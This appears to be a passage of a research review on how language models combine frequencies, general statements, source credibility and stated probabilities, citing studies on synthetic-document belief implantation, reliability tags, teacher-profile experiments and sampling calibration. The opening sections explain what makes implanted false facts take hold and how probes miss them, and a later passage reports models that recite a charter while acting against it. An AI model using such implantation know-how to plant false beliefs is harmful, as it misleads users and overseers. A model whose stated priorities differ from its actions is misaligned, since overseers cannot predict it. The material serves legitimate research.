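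A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers fitted probes specifically to separate false statements from true ones across these facts and 20 others they had not implanted, holding out one fact at a time for testing. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before then.

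Even a successful probe may be detecting something other than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues included implanted true facts so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting synthetic text. But the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have relied on that difference.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translated activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared, a method that needs no labelled true and false statements. These words were prominent when the original model had a false fact in its prompt, but not after a model had undergone synthetic document fine-tuning on that fact.

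The researchers also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a tag at the start. The model could then act on a new false fact placed in a tag in its prompt. On simple questions, the share of replies that acted on such a fact rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The new model used words about falsehood as rarely as a model fine-tuned on that one fact, but it abandoned the fact more easily when users pushed back. The absence of such words therefore does not guarantee a firm belief either.

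Implanting one fact can also disturb unrelated knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability that the models would continue with "real". Models fine-tuned on a single false fact lost some of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, although their scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The model trained on thousands of facts kept more of that ability.

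### What makes the documents work

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents mattered by starting with a poor set. Some documents contradicted the description of the false world, some only hinted at the fact, and some had obvious signs of machine writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". A language model then revised the set in several ways, each focused on a different feature. Removing contradictions and stating the fact more directly each made training much better at instilling the false fact. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

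Another set of revisions changed how credible the documents looked. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The results were about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

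The number of documents also mattered. False facts usually took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the egregious ones benefited from more. Repeating documents did not always work as well as adding new ones. For one egregious fact, training for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 cut the belief rate on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%. With the total held at 40,000 documents, greater variety made little difference on direct questions but made the model much better at using the fact in related reasoning. The same number of assertions can therefore affect a wider range of a model's answers when they come in different settings, an effect that a count of assertions misses.

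The researchers did not set the share of documents that contradicted the false fact, so the results don't measure the effect of frequency, such as how much belief falls when that share rises from 10% to 30%. The revisions also did not vary the stated probability that the fact was true.

### Learning which sources to rely on

Slocum and colleagues tested credibility because an earlier experiment had suggested that it matters. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. The first stage used made-up aliases for famous people. Some documents were definitions, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and others were questions with answers, such as what xyz did and the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as reliable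 and unreliable tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.

In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. It then answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the difference had to come from the first stage. The effect was small but statistically clear across 20 runs. It first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

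The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition almost equally well, but the tag changed how much a definition affected its answers to other questions. As with body B, a close fit to one kind of sentence did not determine the effect on other kinds.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition agreed with the answers. Tags that were right half the time had no effect. Tags that were right 95% of the time outweighed the evidence about individual aliases. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though answers in its training data contradicted the wrong definitions.

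One result doesn't fit the idea that the model gives extra weight to definitions with the reliable tag. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a new tag worked better than those with the reliable one. The researchers can't explain this, and it did not recur when they merged the two stages. The model may mainly have learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag.

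They suggest two mechanisms, which may both operate. After the first stage of training, an update on a reliably tagged definition may also improve the answers to related questions. In support of this, they found that updates on definitions and updates on the related questions pointed in more similar directions when the definitions had the reliable tag. The network may also store the two kinds of definition differently and learn to retrieve only one kind when answering. A probe could not recover the tag from the model's activations during a question, so the model is unlikely to look up the tag at that point.

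### Can both findings hold?

The two findings are compatible because only one of the experiments gave the model new evidence about which sources were reliable. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training set, the tag predicted whether a definition would help with other documents. Slocum and colleagues changed names and institutions without adding evidence about their accuracy. Any effect had to come from associations formed in earlier training, where a famous name may be a poor guide to accuracy because people attach famous names to false claims too. Their documents also agreed with one another, and with 40,000 of them supporting the same fact, the credibility of the source may have made little difference.

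Evidence for this reading comes from *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which did set sources against each other. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five versions in one style gave one set of details, and five in another style gave different details. The researchers counted how often the model assigned higher probability to the details from the first style. Because each style had the same number of versions, a model with no preference between them should score about 50%.

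| First style against second | Score for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Correct spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

The style of a document can therefore make a model favor one of two equally frequent details. The scores don't measure how strong that preference is, because 51 to 49 counts the same as 99 to 1. But the test avoids the flaw that Krestnikov identified, since each detail has only one rival, which is equally frequent.

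Li, Cao and colleagues then varied which style agreed with the rest of the data. For some people, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported either the newspaper or the novel version. When this support was evenly balanced, the preference for newspapers over novels nearly vanished. When novels had nine supporting biographies for every one that supported newspapers, the preference reversed, even for people with no added biographies. Invented newspaper names produced a similar effect. The model gave more weight to styles and sources that agreed with other documents.

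On this account, a source's credibility is partly a summary of past frequencies. It matters most when documents conflict and the source has a record that the model could learn. But the number of times a claim is repeated can matter more than the credibility of its source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models preferred claims from institutions in prompts, but that repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Nobody has yet repeated the synthetic-document experiment with credible and dubious sources disagreeing about the same fact, which would test the explanation directly.

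### How plausible the claim was beforehand

How readily a model adopts a claim also depends on what it learned before. Slocum and colleagues compared two measures of how plausible each of their 24 false facts was to the original model. The first was a kind of stated estimate, the model's own rating from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true), and it only weakly predicted how well the model would adopt the fact. The second came from the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, and it accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. In this case, the token probabilities contained useful information that the model's rating lacked.

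The correlation concerns where a belief ends up, so it doesn't show how far fine-tuning moved it. An ideal reader updates by multiplying the odds of a claim by the strength of the evidence. If the evidence multiplies the odds by 100, a claim rises from 1% to 50%, from 30% to 98%, or from 90% to 99.9%. The claim that began at 90% ends highest but moves least in percentage points. Some of the false events dated after the original training data already scored high before any fine-tuning, so part of the correlation reflects their starting scores. Separating the starting score from the change would require the same readout before and after fine-tuning, on an unbounded scale such as log odds.

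The arithmetic also shows why a model can stay uncertain after training on documents that all agree. Body B might leave a model doubtful that the bridge was closed if everything else it had learned made closure unlikely. The relevant proportion includes the older training text, which usually no one has counted.

### Disputed facts in real text

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies conflicts that arise naturally, using questions about three kinds of fact. The researchers took 2,500 static facts with no recorded edits in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and 2,495 temporal facts that editors had changed more than once. To find 694 disputed facts, they searched controversial Wikipedia articles for words that one editor had changed and another had changed back. They removed likely vandalism and synonyms, and people checked the resulting questions. The checkers agreed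 only moderately, which suggests that genuine disputes are hard to identify.

The researchers expected models to be less certain about facts on which the training text disagrees. They sampled ten answers to each question from three assistant models of about 7 billion parameters each, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated an uncertainty score.

| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
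| Llama-2 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

Disputed facts had the highest score in two of the models, but in Qwen2 they scored about the same as static ones. Without a supporting passage, the models answered only 9–13% of the static questions correctly, so much of their uncertainty probably came from a lack of knowledge rather than from conflicting documents. The score averages the negative log-probabilities of groups of answers. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so the score can also rise with answer length.

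Marjanović and colleagues then gave the models a passage that supported a particular answer. Llama-2 switched to that answer in 78% of static cases, 61% of temporal cases and 64% of disputed cases. The other models showed the same order, with static facts the easiest to change. On the temporal facts, Llama-2's uncertainty score had almost no correlation with how far a passage shifted its answers, although a model might be expected to be easier to persuade when it is less certain. The number of past edits was a better but still weak predictor, and answers about facts with more edits tended to shift less.

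Real conflicts also look different inside the network. Pham and colleagues copied activations from models trained without conflicting documents into models trained with them, to see whether this would switch the answer. In all four models, this switched the answer less often for facts from this dataset than for invented biographies. In Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, copying activations at the best layer switched 43% of answers about real facts and 62% of those about invented people. They also found that components specialised for just one of the competing answers were much more common with the invented biographies.

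The number of times editors reversed a change shows that people disagreed, but not how many training documents took each side. Two editors can keep reversing each other's changes to a word that nearly every other source agrees on. The proportion of documents on each side is therefore unknown for the real questions, whereas knowing it made it possible to tell whether Krestnikov's models had copied their documents or departed from them.

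## Fine-tuning on statements that conflict with the frequencies

Suppose someone asks a language model for a London weather report dated 2050. Its training text contains thousands of old reports, but also scientific papers that predict a warmer climate, so the model could copy the old temperatures or raise them. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) starts from this example. The coin experiments gave models only individual outcomes, whereas Meinke and Evans put individual examples and general statements in the same training set and made some of them conflict.

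### Teachers from a held-out country

The main task was to write short profiles of teachers. Each training example had a prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:" and a completion that began with "Male" or "Female", followed by a name, an age and a sentence about the teacher. GPT-4 wrote 300 of these profiles. In half of the runs, teachers from European countries were male with probability 0.8 and teachers from African countries were female with probability 0.8. The other runs swapped the continents, so a model's earlier associations could not explain the results.

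The researchers left six countries out of the profiles, two each from Europe, Africa and Asia, and added statements about them. In the statements, almost all teachers were women in one country on each continent and men in the other. GPT-4 wrote 200 paraphrases of each claim. About half affirmed it ("almost all are women") and half denied the opposite ("almost none are men"). If all 200 paraphrases were used for each country, a training set had about 1,200 statements, four times the number of profiles.

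Suppose European teachers are 80% male in the profiles, and Italy is a held-out country whose statements favour women. A model that extends the European pattern would give "Female" a probability of about 0.2 after "Teacher from Italy:". Meinke and Evans expect a model that follows the statements to give it about 0.9. Only two of the six countries in a run, one European and one African, have statements that conflict with the pattern in the profiles. The statements about the other country on each of those continents agree with the pattern, and the profiles contain no pattern for Asia.

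The conflict is also indirect, because the training set has no profiles of Italians. If it had many, and 80% were male, the loss would be lowest when the model gave "Female" a probability of 0.2, whatever statements appeared elsewhere in the data. Without such profiles, the loss doesn't determine the probability after "Teacher from Italy:", just as body B didn't determine it for the bare sentence about the bridge. The experiment therefore tests which kind of evidence a model generalises from when neither kind determines the probability.

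### How far the statements moved the models

For each held-out country, the researchers compared a model trained on profiles and statements with one trained on profiles alone. Their measure, the *direction-adjusted effect*, is a change in log-odds:

effect = s × [log(P(Female) / P(Male)) with statements − log(P(Female) / P(Male)) without]

Here s is +1 if the statements favour women and −1 if they favour men, so a positive effect is always a shift towards the statements. The unit is the *nat*, because the logarithms are natural. An effect of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Going from a probability of 0.2 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by 36, which is an effect of 3.58 nats.

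A third version of the training set added statements about countries that did appear in the profiles, and these statements matched the profiles. This agreement gave the models some evidence that the statements were reliable, much as the tags did in the experiment with aliases for famous people.

| Model | Parameters | Effect of statements (nats) | Effect with confirmed statements added (nats) | Where the statements alone would move 20% |
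|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 330 million | 0.31 | 0.61 | 25% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 0.56 | 23% |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 0.50 | 26% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 0.52 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 1.46 | 1.61 | 52% |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.99 | 1.12 | 40% |

All the effects are positive, but the models' probabilities stayed well short of what the statements implied. The largest GPT-3 model moved about a seventh of the distance from 0.2 to 0.9 in log-odds, and the smaller Llama-2 model moved about two fifths. An earlier workshop version of *Tell, Don't Show* fairly called the effect "clear and systematic", and the full paper is also right to stress that it is small in absolute terms.

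Model size made little difference. The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, has more than 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the effect rose only from 0.31 to 0.52 nats, with a dip in between. With confirmed statements added, the effect barely changed. Even the increase to 0.52 could be noise, since davinci's average was 0.69 nats over four runs and 0.52 over eight. The effect in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model was almost three times as large as in davinci, which has 25 times as many parameters. This difference may come from the training procedure, because the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models themselves but used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.

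Confirmed statements increased the effect in every model, but by less than one might expect. The gain for davinci was only 0.12 nats, whereas a careful reader who had checked many of a source's statements against the profiles and found them accurate would rely much more on the rest.

### Refusals and weather reports

The second task used the assistant model Llama-2 7B Chat. The researchers trained it on 24 short conversations in which the assistant refused to give advice about body parts, such as an infected ear, but gave advice about broken objects, such as a chair. Refusals always began with "Sorry" and advice with "Sure". Four other body parts and four other objects appeared only in statements about how chatbots should respond to questions about them. According to these statements, chatbots should give advice on two of the items in each category and refuse to give it on the other two.

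After training on the conversations alone, the model gave the expected first word the higher probability for 95% of questions about held-out items. The median probability of "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts. Over 20 runs with different held-out items, adding the statements moved the log-odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" by an average of 0.58 nats in the intended direction (95% confidence interval ±0.36). Adding confirmed statements as well gave an effect of 0.42 (±0.36). The intervals overlap too much to show that confirmation made the statements less effective, but confirmation clearly didn't make them much more effective.

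Meinke and Evans write that 0.58 nats would raise the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 3%, but by their own definition it would rise only to 1.8%. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which the shift multiplies by e^0.58, or 1.79. Reaching 3% would take 1.12 nats, which is nearly twice the measured effect and outside the confidence interval. The paper doesn't derive the 3%, but the researchers may have applied the shift twice, once to each word, since 1.16 nats would give 3.1%. The formula for the mean also mistakenly sums the effects on different items, where the text describes an average. This can't account for the 3%, because treating 0.58 as a sum would make the effect on each item even smaller.

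In the third task, which was again about weather, the researchers fine-tuned davinci on 300 reports in which the chance of rain rose steadily from 20% in January towards 80% in December, or did the reverse. They left out reports for November and December and added statements that almost all days in one of these months were sunny and almost all days in the other rainy. Without the statements, the model gave the missing months probabilities between those for October and January, as if the months formed a circle, instead of continuing the trend. The statements moved its predictions by 0.34 nats (±0.17), which Meinke and Evans correctly convert to a move from 20% to 26%.

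They also tried alternating the chance of rain between 80% and 20%. When it alternated by month, the effect of the statements was about the same, at 0.33 nats (±0.24). When it alternated by year, the statements had no measurable effect (−0.01 ± 0.22, from four runs). This exception is unexplained, and it weakens the abstract's claim that the effect is consistent across the three domains. Perhaps a statement has less influence when the examples supply a clear rule, since the models continued the yearly pattern into unseen years but not the monthly one into unseen months. However, models also extended the pattern for continents to new countries, and statements still had an effect there.

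### Could the models be matching keywords?

Word co-occurrence alone might produce all these shifts. If "female" often occurs near "Italy" in the statements, training could make the model more likely to write "Female" whenever "Italy" is in the prompt, regardless of what the statements mean. The paraphrases partly guard against this. "There are scarcely any male teachers in Italy" puts "male" near "Italy", so a model that relied on co-occurrence would shift the wrong way, toward "Male". With roughly equal numbers of affirmations and denials, their co-occurrence effects should roughly cancel.

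Meinke and Evans also ran *ablations*, experiments that remove a suspected cause to see whether the effect remains. The table gives the results in nats, without confirmed statements.

| Version of the teacher task | GPT-3, 330 million | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Prompt names the capital, not the country | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
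| Statements name only cities, not the country | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Statements use "men" and "women", never "male" or "female" | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| Profiles give the name before the gender | – | – | 0.87 | – |

The last version is the most convincing. The model generates a name such as Maria or Juan before the word "Female" or "Male", and the name usually determines the gender. A general boost to the word "Female" therefore can't explain an effect of 0.87 nats. But the researchers ran this version on only one model because it required sampling whole profiles.

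The city versions are harder to interpret because a claim about Milan doesn't logically settle the figure for Italy, so even a perfect reasoner should shift its prediction less than in the original task. The smallest GPT-3 model's effect fell from 0.31 to 0.02 nats without the shared gender words, as expected if the model was matching keywords. But with confirmed statements added, the same model's effect fell only by half, from 0.61 to 0.31, so the near-zero result may be partly chance.

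Together, the ablations make exact word matching an unlikely explanation, at least in the larger models, but they don't rule out association between meanings. "Women" is close in meaning to "Female", and "Rome" to "Italy". *Cross-context abduction*, a forum post on a related experiment, describes how such an association could work. Training on text about a chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German might bring the network's representations of "Pangolin" and "German" closer together. Mentioning Pangolin would then make German words more likely, without any inference.

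In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught five models one fact, such as a home city, about each of many invented people. For a fifth of the people, they also taught a second fact that went with the first. When the link was real, as between Paris and speaking French, the models extended it almost perfectly to the other people. They also extended arbitrary links, such as one between a country and a programming language, though less reliably. A model can therefore produce a fact it wasn't taught about a case just because similar facts went together in other cases. Confirmed statements create such pairings because the same countries appear in both the statements and the profiles. The results without confirmed statements are therefore better evidence of understanding, even though the effects are smaller.

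Training only on the denials would be a sharper test. If every statement about Italy were like "almost no teachers are men", a model that had learned only which words appear together would favour "Male", while one that understood the statements would favour "Female". Meinke and Evans do not report this experiment. The experiment might also help explain why their effects were small. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations. If Meinke and Evans's models missed some of the negations, those statements would have pushed them towards the opposite answer from the rest of the training set.

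The researchers conclude that the models showed "rudimentary reasoning abilities". Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the term *out-of-context reasoning* only for conclusions that require non-trivial reasoning, none of it written in the context window. Inferring "this Italian teacher is probably a woman" from "almost all teachers in Italy are women" takes little reasoning, so the teacher task is a modest example at best.

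Meinke and Evans did not settle whether the model recalls the statement as it writes a profile or whether training has already changed its prediction for Italy. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that the core of such reasoning happens during training.

### Rates and instructions are not probabilities

"Almost all teachers in Italy are women" states a rate, from which the reader has to infer that a teacher picked at random is very likely to be a woman. The weather statements work the same way. The statements in the refusal task are instructions, such as "chatbots should answer questions about elbows", and don't give a likelihood. No statement in the three tasks contained a number, and none varied in strength, so the results can't show whether a model would respond differently to "60% of teachers are women" and "95% of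 teachers are women".

The experiment also kept the proportion in the teacher profiles fixed at 80 to 20, so its results can't be used to estimate how many extra profiles it would take to offset a given statement.

Every result is also the probability of a continuation, and the researchers never asked the models what share of Italian teachers are women. A model could have answered "about 95%" and still given "Female" a probability of 0.3 after the profile prompt, because the statements are closer in form to an answer about a share than to a profile. The measurement favoured the examples because they trained the models to begin a profile with a gender, while the statements trained them to write whole sentences about a country.

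The effects may also be small because the models saw little training text for each claim. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 full documents for each false fact, whereas Meinke and Evans used about 200 single sentences per claim. Their models are also several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

### Later work on statements and examples

Baines and colleagues tested a much larger conflict in 2026. They invented a world in which a clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, which sets rules for sharing work fairly, or hire the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, then on ordinary assistant conversations, and finally on 8,192 example assignments. In the basic version, the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest in every example, so the examples fitted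 both rules. The test used assignments in which the two rules led to different crews.

GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of test cases after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the rules conflicted and the assistant chose the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. The table shows how the evidence combines in two smaller models, giving the share of charter choices with 50 million tokens of documents.

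| Model | Earlier documents | Examples that fit both rules | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | unrelated | 9% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | about the charter | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | unrelated | 22% | 8% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | about the charter | 65% | 9% | 88% |

In the 12-billion-parameter model, either 50 million tokens of documents or 164 examples raised the rate from 22% to 65%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the documents hardly changed the rate unless some examples also favoured the charter. Model size therefore mattered more than it had in the teacher task, at least up to a threshold. The larger model's rate also rose with the amount of text, from 18% with 1 million tokens of charter documents to 39% with 5 million and 49% with 19 million.

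The result is less strange than the comparison of 164 examples with 190 million tokens suggests. The other 8,028 examples fit both rules equally well, so the loss on them doesn't favour either rule. Where the rules disagree, every example favours the cheapest crew, and a model that copies the proportion within that context will nearly always choose it. Meinke and Evans avoided this situation by leaving Italy out of the profiles. Statements can influence a prediction when the examples leave it open, but have much less influence once even a few examples settle it. But the effect was not equally strong in both directions. In GLM-4.5-Air, documents about profit-seeking clerks produced 92% cheapest-crew choices, and 164 examples favouring the charter reduced this only to 46%.

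The same models still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation after the 164 examples had changed their choices. Anyone who relied on such a model's stated priorities would predict its behaviour badly. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

Some of the documents' influence came from the worked examples in them. About half of the charter documents worked through particular assignments, and the rest only described the rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with the same amount of description, the 12-billion-parameter model's charter rate rose from 22% to 37%. The usual mixture raised it to 65%, so description alone produced about a third of the gain.

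In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B either on about 3,000 documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals or on questions with compassionate answers. The model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, and the model trained on answers scored 40%. This comparison can't show that documents are the better format, because the first model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples, even though these didn't contradict the documents.

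Studies also disagree on whether descriptions change behaviour. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), models trained on political conversations carried the views over to a separate task on gender bias. But training on documents about subjects such as factory farming changed only the attitudes models expressed when asked directly, not what they did in related tasks. Slocum and colleagues' models did use implanted facts in practical tasks. The choice of subject may explain the difference, since a model can put an oven temperature directly into a recipe, while a fact about factory farming doesn't dictate any particular action.

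Statements may also help a model learn from examples. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Axolotl that uses words beginning with vowels. They then trained it in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of such words. According to *Cross-context abduction*, the earlier account of this study, half the words in the model's replies began with vowels after four rounds, while a model without the descriptions needed seven rounds to reach that level. GPT-4o mini showed no such benefit. The comparison model had no earlier fine-tuning, so part of the gain might come from the extra training instead of the content of the descriptions.

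One practical response is to turn statements into the kind of text the model will have to produce. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that models can generalise more flexibly from information in a prompt than from the same information in fine-tuning. They therefore put the training data in a prompt, had models draw inferences from it, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning set, which improved generalisation. For the teacher task, this could mean adding sentences such as "a teacher from Italy is probably a woman", or even profiles in the proportion the statement implies. Adding profiles would probably work, but it would do so by turning the statement into frequency evidence.

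The closest later work with explicit numbers is *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. One of its two methods trains the model on the intended probability of each next token instead of on random draws. Both methods also improved sampling in ordinary language, but sometimes made arithmetic worse. In these tests, however, the prompt contains the distribution. A version of the teacher task could put "70% of teachers in Italy are women" in a training document and later prompt the model with "Teacher from Italy:". The model would then have to use the number it learned in training, because the prompt would not contain it.

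## Probabilities stated in a prompt, in numbers and in words

When a prompt states a probability, the model doesn't have to recall it from training. If the prompt also contains no record of outcomes, nothing in it contradicts the stated figure, and a model could turn "70%" into a continuation probability of 0.7, but assistant models seldom do. Their preferences for particular words, numbers and list positions still affect the probabilities they assign. When the prompt uses a phrase such as "probably" instead of a number, a model's knowledge of the subject can also change how it interprets the phrase.

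### Marbles in a bag

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tests whether twelve models' probabilities match the exact odds implied by a prompt. In a typical prompt, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model fills in the colour of the marble drawn. Red should get a probability of about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

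The researchers built 165,000 such prompts from 5 templates, 300 pairs of numbers and 110 ordered pairs of colours. Every pair of colours appeared in both orders with the same numbers, so they could separate the effect of the numbers from the effects of the words and their order. They instructed the assistant models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the prompt.

Their score is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. When a model gives all its probability to the two colours, dividing the distance by √2 gives the average error in the probability of either colour.

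| Model or simple strategy | Distance | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% on the more numerous colour | 0.15 | 11 |
| Random probabilities between 27% and 73% | 0.27 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 28 |
| Always 100% on the more numerous colour | 0.47 | 33 |
| Always 100% on the colour named first | 0.71 | 50 |

GPT-3.5 did best of the twelve assistant models, but it still did worse than a baseline of random probabilities near one half. Most of the error came from putting too much probability on one colour. The correct probabilities have an average entropy of 0.81 bits. The assistant versions of the open models averaged 0.50 bits less entropy than their base versions, but the base versions are hard to score because they gave only 30–54% of their probability to the two colours.

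Part of this behaviour fits the third target that Wagner and Abend describe, the best single answer. To be right as often as possible, a model should put all its probability on red, even when there are 99 red marbles and 98 of another colour. But that can't explain why it also mattered which colours the prompt named and in what order. When a prompt named purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers in one set, including those with more white marbles. When white came first, it tended to pick the more numerous colour. Llama-3.1-8B often favoured whichever colour came second.

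Lovering and colleagues also checked whether the models' errors were related to how common the numbers are in text. They counted how often each number appears in Dolma, a 3-trillion-token collection, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. In base models, errors were larger when the gap between the two numbers' frequencies was larger (correlations of 0.55 to 0.71). In OpenAI's four assistant models, errors were smaller when the gap was larger (−0.40 to −0.61), and results for the other assistant models were mixed.

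The researchers treat these correlations as effects of frequency, but the odds themselves could produce both the positive and the negative ones. Small numbers are generally more common in text than large ones, so 10 and 99 probably differ a lot in frequency, and they also give lopsided odds. A model that always picks the more numerous colour is nearly right about 10 and 99 but badly wrong about 50 and 51, while a model that stays near one half makes the opposite errors. Comparing pairs of numbers with similar odds but different frequencies would show whether frequency has its own effect. The effects of colour and order are better evidence that habits from training override the stated odds, because the design held the numbers fixed.

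### Valid answers with the wrong odds

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten tasks that involve chance, such as rolling a die or picking a card. One version of each prompt left the odds implicit, and the other added a cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". All the models' answers were possible outcomes. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to its answers.

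| Task | Correct | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, cue | DeepSeek, no cue | DeepSeek, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Pick a card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.4 |

Both models flipped heads and rolled a four every time. The word "fair" barely changed GPT-4.1's die rolls, and "uniformly at random" made DeepSeek almost certain to draw the seven of hearts. Yet both models gave the correct distribution when the researchers asked about it. A continuation probability of 0.924 for "4" is therefore the model's chance of replying "4", not the chance that a die lands on four.

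The study used only five replies per prompt. This matters little for GPT-4.1's coin and die results, because the study took those probabilities from the model rather than from a count of replies. DeepSeek's figures are less trustworthy. Without the cue, it answered four in all five replies, although its reported probability for four averaged 0.3. At that probability, five fours in a row should happen less than 1% of the time.

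In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the odds, its answer switched to B. The stated probabilities determined which answer the model gave but not how often it gave it. Raising the temperature to OpenAI's maximum of 2 wouldn't fix this on some targets, where the top two answers' raw scores differed by about 14 nats. Odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a difference of 0.85 nats, so producing them would take a temperature of about 17.

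GPT-4o wrote 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the same distribution, but it could have copied them from the prompt. A harder test used 100 opinion-survey questions without giving the distribution of answers. The researchers measured error by *total variation*, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. GPT-4o's descriptions had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as each of 100 invented people and the researchers pooled the answers. So its stated estimates were more accurate even when it had no distribution to copy.

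A small model may hardly use the probability stated in its prompt. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, and it gave heads a probability of 0.678. They then trained it with a reward for outcomes it produced too rarely and a penalty for those it produced too often, which lowered the figure to 0.041, still about eight times the stated probability.

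### Base models and favourite numbers

Base models follow stated odds more closely than assistant models do. Jang and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of three models on a 70/30 target. The base versions missed by 3 to 15 percentage points. The assistant versions of Mistral and Qwen missed by 30, as they would if they always gave the more likely answer. Llama's assistant version missed by only 2 points, but it did worse than its base version on average over five targets. In OLMo 2, the average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the three later training stages. Next-token training therefore seems to teach a rough tendency to follow odds in a prompt, and assistant training seems to weaken it.

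Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found a similar difference when they asked models for a random digit. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit between 5% and 14%, while the later version gave 66% to a single digit.

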